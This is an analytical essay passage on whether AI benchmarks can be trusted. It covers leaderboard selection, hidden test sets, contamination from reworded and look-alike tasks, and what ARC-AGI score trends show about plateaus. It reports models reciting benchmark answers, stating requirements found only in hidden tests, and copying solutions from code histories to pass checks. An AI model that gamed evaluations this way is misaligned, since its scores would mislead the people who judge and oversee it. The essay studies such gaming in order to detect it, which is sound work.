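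LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as the system can handle. It also points out that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margin of error. By its calculation, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

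The operators are right that luck alone accounts for well under 100 points. The identical models had margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best-scoring of 27 identical copies would look about 21 points better than it was, and new votes would gradually correct the error. But new votes don't remove the advantage a company gains by choosing the version that visitors like best. LMArena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. It does help predict what visitors will like, but it can raise a model's score without making the model more capable in other respects.

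Access to the questions may matter more. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, the result suggests that a company can prepare for the kind of question visitors ask without seeing the exact questions in advance.

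### What outsiders can't check

Keeping a test set private makes cheating harder, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42%, or 147 of the original 350. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Every model's score rose, although the rankings stayed similar. For about a year and a half, people had been citing scores that understated what the models could do, and few outsiders could have noticed. Public tests contain errors too, but anyone who finds one can report it.

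ARC-AGI has a less serious version of this problem. Outsiders can't settle whether the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are easier or harder than the hidden ones, and the foundation's own documents are inconsistent on this point. Beger and colleagues checked whether models solved ConceptARC tasks with the intended rules, but outsiders can't do the same for the hidden tasks.

### Ways to reduce the cost

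Organisers can publish a hidden set once they have finished with it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one for development after its round ends. Publication would let outsiders find errors and examine what the tasks required, though only after people had cited the scores. The organisers then have to write a replacement, and the new ImageNet photographs show how easily a replacement can differ in difficulty. Running the same older models on both sets would measure the difference.

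An independent custodian that takes no money from the companies it tests could own the tasks and control who sees them. It could also adopt two rules that Singh and colleagues recommend: publish every score, including those of private model versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. These measures would address special access. Tasks could still leak through companies' servers unless the companies let the custodian run their models on its own machines, which they have commercial reasons to refuse.

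New tasks avoid leaks if the organisers test every model before any company can train on the tasks. Each new round requires more writing and human testing, which is expensive for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3.

For some subjects, organisers don't need to keep the test set secret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI has stated them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Anyone can inspect the problems, and there were no solutions to leak when the benchmark began. This works only where a computer can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Grid puzzles can't be checked this way, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the designer's. Unsolved problems also can't meet Chollet's requirement that tasks be easy for people.

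## Contamination and training on look-alike tasks

Keeping a test private doesn't stop a developer from training a model on other tasks in the same style. People often call this contamination, the same word they use for training on the test itself. The invented puzzle about coloured outlines can show the difference:

| What the training data contains | Example | What the model gets better at |
|---|---|---|
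| The test task itself | The outline puzzle and its answer | That task |
| A disguised copy | The same puzzle, rotated and in other colours | That task, and sometimes similar ones |
| Look-alike tasks | Thousands of other puzzles about filling shapes and finding gaps | Any task in this style, including hidden ones |

If the training data contains an exact copy of a test task, the model can recall the answer. A disguised copy still gives it the rule, so it only has to adapt the answer. Training on either is cheating, like seeing the exam paper in advance, although developers often do it by accident because they train on so much of the internet. Training on look-alike tasks is closer to practising on past papers, which schools encourage. It is a problem only if someone wants to infer from the score how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, as ARC-AGI's designers do.

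### Recited tests and disguised copies

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to catch exact copies. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let the models keep writing after answering. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo. A comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9%.

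The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited task as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. This probably overcorrects, because ERNIE could have solved some of those tasks anyway. If the method caught every copy, ERNIE's real average is between the two figures. The other three models' averages are also in that range, so the experiment shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but not that it is the weakest of the four.

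Hidden grading rules can also leak. The paper cites an earlier report on Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model that solves programming tasks. In 23% of its attempts, K3.1 stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. The previous version never did. In the paper's own smaller check, K3.1 did this on 9 of 63 tasks and the previous version on 1. A model can guess some requirements. When one task asked for a chorale in the style of Bach, K3.1 stated the vocal ranges that the tests would check, but standard ranges are in any harmony textbook. Guesswork is a weaker explanation for why the model kept following an old rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it.

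Reworded copies are more common and harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for passages that pose the same problem as a test task in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the competition site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters look for matching text, and none removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

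To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. Because the puzzles resemble one another, accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. With a more realistic amount of contamination, four reworded versions of each puzzle among 10,000 training examples, three models gained 10 to 11 points on the held-out half.

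Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. The evidence that they didn't extend is weaker. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on a second set of detective puzzles both before and after training, but guessing would give 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for it to show any improvement. In programming, training on reworded MBPP tasks did raise the score on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

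### Writing the test again

Researchers can't usually inspect a company's training data, but they can write new questions and see whether scores fall. The best-known example uses GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, which they called GSM1k, and took unusual care to match the difficulty:

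- When people had to pick out the one new problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, and chance would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. With more than a thousand problems in each set, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on the new set, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

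Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorisation explained the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of the old questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave that text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used artificially generated mathematics data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data revealed the correct reasoning for the old questions without including the questions, so look-alike training was already a plausible explanation in 2024.

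Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, kept the old questions and changed the details. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. These are some of the results for 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% |
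| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues say that every model did worse on the new versions, but their results show lower averages for 22 of the 25. The original scores are also imprecise, since a model that gets 88 of 100 questions right has a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer. The large number of models that dropped adds little evidence, because all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would lose a few points.

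Scores dropped much more when the questions included an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%. The drop shows a real weakness, but it isn't evidence of contamination, because the remark makes the question harder.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with 16 newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a language model turn each problem into a small program that generates new versions and calculates their answers. They applied this method to GSM8K and problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. As a control, they used Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard but much less widely known.

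| Test | Difficulty for these models | How widely it has circulated | Change on new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | easy | very widely | +0.35 points |
| Beyond-AIME | hard | little | almost none |
| AIME 2025 | hard | widely, but for less time | about −7 points |
| AIME 2024 | hard | widely | −14.2 points |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of AIME 2024, and the average score fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the large drops occurred only on tests that were both hard and well known. That would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little of this effect in the leading models, because remembering an answer doesn't help a model that can solve the problem anyway. If so, contamination inflates scores most on tests near the limit of what models can do, which are the tests people cite as evidence of progress.

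The size of the drop is less certain than it looks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 14 points corresponds to about four of them, and the confidence intervals cover variation between models but not between problems. Competition problems also tend to use numbers chosen to allow a short solution, and changing the numbers may remove that shortcut. The Beyond-AIME control only partly addresses this worry, because its problems may depend less on such shortcuts.

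A similar test of programming lacks such a control. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two models lost 13 and 16 points when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. The scores may have fallen only because the changed tasks are harder.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed the tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it after 18 months.

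The first problem was faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. If a model can't pass any of the flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, close to the 80.9% already reached.

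The second was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three models could recite details of some official repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

Together, these faults reward contamination, because a model that has seen the official repair knows the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned that Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had added a certain option around version 4.1, and the tests required that option. But an experienced Django programmer might have known this too, so it can be hard to tell contamination from expertise when tasks come from well-known software. OpenAI's examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many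 points this added.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so even if the top model passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair would pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' edit histories.

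### How look-alike training works

ARC-AGI's designers tried to make memorisation useless by giving every puzzle its own rule. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer can get around this with a loop:

1. A model generates new tasks in the style of the benchmark.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A reliable automatic check picks out the correct solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to them.
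5. The improved model starts again from the first step.

The loop can produce millions of tasks. Suppose that puzzle designers combine basic rules from a stock of 200, such as "fill closed shapes" or "copy the colour of the nearest object". There are 19,900 ways to choose two rules, so a million random two-rule puzzles would include each pair about 50 times. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three, so a million random three-rule puzzles would cover just over half of them. Even if nobody has published a hidden puzzle, the model may therefore have practised the same combination of rules, and would only have to recognise it rather than work it out.

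The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of its benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. The model is unlikely to have guessed them, since 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan in the usual numbering of colours on computer terminals.

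The colour names are strong evidence that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC data. But the public puzzles and their colour code have been online since 2019, so almost any model trained on the internet would have seen them. The names don't show that Google generated look-alike puzzles, let alone that hidden tasks leaked. They also don't show how much of the score came from this exposure, because knowing that 3 is green doesn't help a model work out a puzzle's rule.

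Changing the code for the colours can help answer that question. GPT-5.2's scores fell when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with punctuation marks, but the marks may have been harder to read. Shuffling the ten digits would avoid that problem. A drop in a model's score would then show that it relies on the usual code, but a steady score would prove less, because people who generate practice puzzles often shuffle the colours too.

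### Claude Opus 5 and the Witness puzzles

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The previous record was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a low score that OpenAI attributed partly to ARC Prize's memory settings. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison. Less than two months before, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had reported a score of 1.5% for that model. ARC Prize credited the jump to stronger logical reasoning and noted that Opus 5 had translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before.

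The Decoder reported a less impressive result from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data for this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, but it has not explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

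Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though its total score was far lower. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve on Witness as a whole, but by much less.

The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency when it calculates scores, so a benchmark with a different scoring rule could show a much smaller change for the same improvement in play. The foundation's harness may also have kept Opus 4.8 from showing all it could do, since the model did far better on the public games in Claude Code. If Opus 5 had only become better at writing down what it needed to remember, its official score could have risen a lot without much change in how well it reasoned about games.

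The most suspicious detail is that Opus 5 stated the rules before its first move. A player can't work out hidden rules without trying something unless the game looks like one they know. It seems likely that Opus 5 had practised on similar games and also became somewhat better at unfamiliar ones. The Witness results support a real improvement, but a narrower one than a twentyfold increase in score suggests.

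The same question applies to later models, and there is some evidence of transfer for GPT-6 Astra. Zeng and colleagues found that it could win most of the text games in DiG-bench with only a basic harness, and practice on grid games alone is unlikely to explain that result.

### Hidden tasks unlike the public ones

The foundation addresses this by making the hidden tasks out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the public examples. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the hidden games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, with little overlap. A developer who generates variations on the public games will therefore cover only a small part of the test.

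This makes look-alike training more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Although the foundation can make its games differ from the public ones, it can't ensure that they differ from training data it has never seen. Every game still has to follow the same published design rules, so anyone can generate many kinds of games that fit them. Solutions are also easy to check, because the game registers when a player completes a level. In ARC Prize's tests with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra still got a near-perfect score on the semi-private games. Either the model could handle games quite unlike the public ones, or its training had covered far more than those games, and the remedy can't show which.

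Deliberately making the hidden games different from the public ones also makes cheating harder to detect. If the two sets were similar in kind and equally hard, a model that did much better on the public games would probably have memorised them. When the sets differ, even a model that hasn't memorised anything might do worse on the hidden games.

The games are also more familiar to some of the people who set the human baseline than to others. The designers avoided similarities with existing video games, but someone who has played many video games already knows to look for switches, keys and moving obstacles. A strict comparison would have to account for both the players' practice and the model's.

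### Whether practice is overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system for particular public games and then testing it on the same ones. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing it for ARC-style games in general, for instance by training on look-alikes. The second use of the word is unusual because an overfitted model normally fails on new examples, whereas a system trained on look-alikes succeeds on new games of that type. *ARC-AGI-3* still counts this as overfitting because the system's skill may not extend beyond such games.

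Someone who spends months practising an IQ test really does get better at its puzzles, but psychologists don't take the resulting score at face value because it has become a worse guide to how the person would handle other problems. Similarly, a model trained on tasks that resemble a benchmark can gain real skill at them without its score being good evidence of general intelligence.

Some researchers reply that the inference doesn't matter. If companies can bring every common task into the training data, a model could be enormously useful without being able to cope with anything unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues consider this a valid objection to their work, but answer that developers who take this approach should say so openly. They also doubt that even very good coverage is equivalent to handling new kinds of problems. Ning made a related comparison with programming, where training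 for one test after another did lead to a broad skill. Developers first mastered small benchmarks such as HumanEval, then harder competitions, and ended up with useful coding tools.

If engineers have to build practice tasks and checks for each new field, the model depends on their intelligence, as Chollet argues. But a model that can invent its own exercises in an unfamiliar field, check its answers and improve is learning, and there would be little reason to count this practice against it. In Chollet's formula, the exercises would then count as experience, and we would still need to measure how many the model needs compared with a person.

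### What a fresh test would have to include

A new test in the same style as the old one, like GSM1k, can reveal memorised tasks. It can't reveal look-alike training, which helps just as much on the new tasks. For that, testers need a second new test of the same ability in a different style:

| Reason for a high score | Old test | New test, same style | New test, different style |
|---|---|---|---|
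| Memorised tasks | high | low | low |
| Look-alike training | high | high | low |
| Broad improvement | high | high | high |

Both new tests need evidence that they are as hard as the old one. People's success rates provide some, as do the scores of older models that nobody could have prepared for the old test. Spiesberger and colleagues add that the model must score well above chance on the comparison test, or that test can't reveal a difference. The tests also have to be large, with about 800 tasks each to detect a true 5-point drop four times out of five for a model that scores about 85%. With only 55 games in each set, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 17 points between two equally hard sets for a model at Opus 5's level.

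Someone could settle the Opus 5 case by running Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with the same harness on three sets of games: the existing hidden games, new ones from the same designers, and hidden-rule games in another format. Testers should report levels completed and actions taken as well as the squared score. If Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 were large on the first two sets and small on the third, training on look-alike games would be the better explanation for the lead. Anthropic could answer part of the question sooner by publishing how many generated games it trained Opus 5 on.

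## Whether a benchmark can show that scaling has reached a plateau

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's can make scores rise faster than models' general ability. Ability can also grow for years while scores hardly move, and commentators then announce that scaling has stalled.

A plateau is a lasting slowdown in the improvement of a system's underlying ability while its developers keep scaling it up. A flat score doesn't establish a plateau, because the test may be too hard or too easy to detect improvement. A few months without a new record score aren't enough either. If companies had stopped building larger models, a lack of progress wouldn't show what larger models could have done.

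### Steady progress on a curved scale

Scores on a test often follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. A common formula for the curve is:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))
```

A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Take a test that starts 6 units above the best system's ability, and let ability rise by exactly 2 units a year:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
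|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% |

Although the system improved at the same pace throughout, a sceptic could point out after one year that its score was still below 2%. The next three years would look like a breakthrough, and the last like a second stall.

Psychologists call the flat stretch at the bottom a floor effect and the one at the top a ceiling effect. ARC-AGI-1 now has a severe ceiling effect. ARC Prize lists ten models from June to November 2026 that all scored 98.5% on it. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten scored from 89.2% to 95.8%. The seven that also have ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 35% to 100% on that test.

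A single model's progress can look different on each version of ARC-AGI. When DeepSeek updated its V4.1 Flash model in October, the model's score stayed at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, rose from 72.9% to 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and nearly doubled on ARC-AGI-3, from 3.3% to 5.8%. Chance could explain much of this, since 5 points on ARC-AGI-2 is only about six puzzles.

Floor effects hide progress that is visible in a model's play. ARC Prize compared two Anthropic models on the first level of the game AR25. Claude Opus 4.7 took 136 actions and never stated the rule, while Opus 4.8 worked out the reflection rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions. Under the squared scoring formula, that difference can multiply the level's score by 32. But the first of AR25's eight levels makes up only 1/36 of the game's score, so even a perfect result on it would add just 0.11 points to an average over the 25 public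 games.

Errors in a test can also create a false ceiling. When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at around 80%, OpenAI found that flawed tasks probably limited the highest fair score to about 84%.

### Sudden abilities and exact answers

Researchers had a similar argument in 2022 and 2023 about abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that seemed to be missing from small language models and to appear abruptly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric often creates the jump. When they gave GPT-3 models credit only for a completely correct sum, scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, symbol by symbol, the same models improved gradually with size.

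ARC-AGI's grid puzzles have the same all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose the correct output has 100 cells and a model's errors are independent of one another:

| Chance that each cell is right | Chance that the whole grid is right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A seemingly small improvement in a model's per-cell accuracy, from 95% to 99%, would raise its score from almost zero to more than a third.

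It would be better to measure the probability a model assigns to the complete correct grid, or to count its successes over thousands of attempts, than to give credit for each cell. In many puzzles, a model could get most cells right by copying the input, without inferring the rule. Schaeffer and colleagues took a similar approach to arithmetic, using larger tests, and found that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

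The jump matters even if the curve is smooth, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is nearly right. For that person, the ability arrives suddenly. The lesson for plateaus is only that a score near zero on an all-or-nothing test can't show whether a system is improving.

### Three versions on one timeline

The table combines the best scores by commercial models on each version. The ARC-AGI-3 column is limited to the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

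| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | near 0% | | |
| Mid-2024 | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | 75.7% | | |
| Spring 2025 | | about 3% | |
| December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% | |
| March 2026 | at least 93% | about 85% | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | 98.5% | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 81.2% |

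The June 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 did not show how fast AI was improving, although someone could have used the first to argue that AI had finished the test and the second to argue that it had hardly begun. Between July and November, the best model's failure rate on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 7.5% to 4.2%. This removed nearly half of the remaining failures, even though a gain of only 3.3 points looks like a slowdown.

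The December 2024 score belongs to a preview of OpenAI's o3, which cost $200 a task at that setting (a far more expensive run passed 85%). By June 2025, ARC Prize was listing the version of o3 that OpenAI had released at 60.8% for $0.50 a task. A chart of scores alone would show o3 losing 15 points over those six months, but not that it had become 400 times cheaper per task.

### Whether the ARC-AGI-3 scores form one series

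A series of scores can reveal a plateau only if the test stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 changed, even with the Standard harness. ARC Prize changed the scoring and updated 15 of the public games in April 2026. It also rewrote the prompt in June, though fewer people noticed.

The original prompt told models that their entire reply would be carried over to the next turn, but not that they could use it for notes. According to ARC Prize, models from most companies did so anyway, but GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1". Since the harness also discarded their private reasoning, they began each turn with no record of it. The new prompt explicitly invites notes. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

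OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was presumably one of the six. It scored 0.43%, and about three months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the new prompt. Alberto described Sol as 20 times better than its predecessor, but Sol also had better instructions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) attributed the scores below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to three kinds of faulty reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the missing notes are another likely cause.

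Anthropic's models apparently wrote notes under both prompts, so their scores are easier to compare. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Opus 5 30.2% and Fable 5.2 81.2%. Most of that rise can't be due to the prompt.

Converting the records to the units of the S-shaped curve changes the picture again. The conversion is ln(score / (1 − score)), and the last column divides each gain by the time since the previous record:

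| Record with the Standard harness | Score | Position on the curve | Units gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, late March | 0.5% | −5.3 | |
| Opus 4.8, 1 June | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 7.8% | −2.5 | 1.4 |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2 September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | 81.2% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The biggest gain in percentage points came between July and September, but progress on the curve was fastest in July and had slowed by a factor of eight by November. Someone who wanted to find a plateau could cite the last column as evidence.

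It would be poor evidence. The July figure is high mainly because two companies happened to release models 15 days apart. The formula also assumes that a score is the share of tasks passed, but ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on squared efficiency. Astra had already reached 99.9% in September with the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning between turns. The leading models therefore fall short of 100% on the Standard harness largely because they have to manage with written notes alone, and further progress on this series would mostly show that models had become better at taking notes.

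Changing a model's settings can move it as far along the curve as months of development do. When OpenAI turned on its memory settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 units, which is about the distance between Opus 5 and Astra.

### What had stalled by 2024

The foundation based its claim that progress toward AGI had stalled on the longest flat stretch in the record, from 2020 to mid-2024. Over that period, developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold, but scores rose only from near zero to 5%.

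The scores up to 2024 can't show whether this was a plateau. If the early models' true success rate was 0.2%, a rise to 5% is a gain of about 3 in log-odds, and another gain of that size would have taken the models to about 50%. A believer in scaling could therefore have argued in 2024 that base models were improving steadily and that their scores were about to rise sharply.

The prediction from that argument seems to have failed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though they had probably seen many of the public puzzles, which had been online for more than six years. This is the best evidence in the series for any kind of plateau.

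The paper gives no scores for these base models, so outsiders can't tell whether their scores rose from 5% to 6% or to 25%. Companies had also shifted much of their effort to reasoning. If they slowed the scaling of pretraining, the condition that scaling continued doesn't hold, and the flat scores would partly reflect a change of priorities.

The finding is also narrower than "pretraining has stopped working", because only the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles in a single step stalled. A base model has to answer directly, and people would also do badly if they had to fill in the output grid at once, with no time to test a rule against the examples. A model that scored 5% when asked directly scored 43% with Greenblatt's method, which shows that it had abilities the direct test missed.

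The distinction is harder to draw in the games. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 using the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off. Astra isn't a base model even in this mode, because OpenAI trained it to reason. A game also gives a model many turns in which to act, observe and revise its plans. A true base model's low score on a puzzle and Astra's high score in this mode can therefore both be correct.

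### More of the same or a new idea

The jump after 2024 came from reasoning models, and the two sides still disagree about whether these models count as scaling or as a new idea. ARC Prize used both descriptions in December 2025, when it wrote about the pace of scaling the new paradigm and said that AGI still needed new ideas.

For the purpose of finding a plateau, it is more useful to ask what happens when developers increase one resource and hold the others fixed. Test results give some hints. Here is how two Anthropic models did on ARC-AGI-2 at different levels of reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize and its page on Opus 5:

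| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 62.2% | |
| medium | 71.7% | |
| high | 72.1% | 88.3% |
| max | not completed | 90.4% |

Opus 4.8 gained less than half a point when it went from medium to high effort, so reasoning for longer had nearly stopped helping that model. Less than two months later, its successor scored 16 points more at the setting with the same name. Anyone judging test-time compute from Opus 4.8 alone would have found a plateau, which a change to the model then removed. Anthropic hasn't published what changed, but it could have been more pretraining, more training in reasoning, or practice on similar puzzles.

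Evaluators can also compare model sizes, because companies sell several models of each generation. In June 2025, larger models had no visible advantage on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize listed Anthropic's mid-size Claude Sonnet 4 at 40% and the larger Opus 4 at 35.7%, both with 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3%, and the larger Pro scored 33.0%.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in order from smallest to largest, had scored 61.3%, 83.9% and 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Gains from size don't look like they have reached a plateau there, although Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes and may have trained them differently. On ARC-AGI-1, the same models scored 89%, 96.5% and 98.5%. The larger models' advantage looks much smaller on that benchmark because all three are near the maximum score.

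### Measures built for trends

A single benchmark can measure only a few units of ability before scores reach its ceiling, so researchers have designed measures that can track progress for longer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long skilled people need for each. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model can work for an hour or reliably do any one-hour task.

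The best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. A plateau would lengthen the doubling time, which could take a while to notice. If the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, the horizon would double over the next 14 months instead of quadrupling. Even then, a measurement that could be off by a factor of two would barely distinguish the two trends.

The supply of long tasks is a bigger problem. Measuring a horizon of several days requires tasks that take people days, and few people will do those repeatedly for researchers to time. If the set contains too few long tasks, researchers can't reliably estimate the horizon of a model that completes nearly all of them, and a ceiling effect returns. Software tasks are also unusually easy for companies to train on, so a real slowdown could affect other kinds of work first and go unnoticed.

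Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale, with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. A hard test can then take over when an easy one reaches its ceiling, as long as enough models have taken both. These are some of the index values from Epoch AI, with the range of uncertainty around each:

| Model | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|
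| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | 141.7–150.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 146.9 | 144.2–152.6 |
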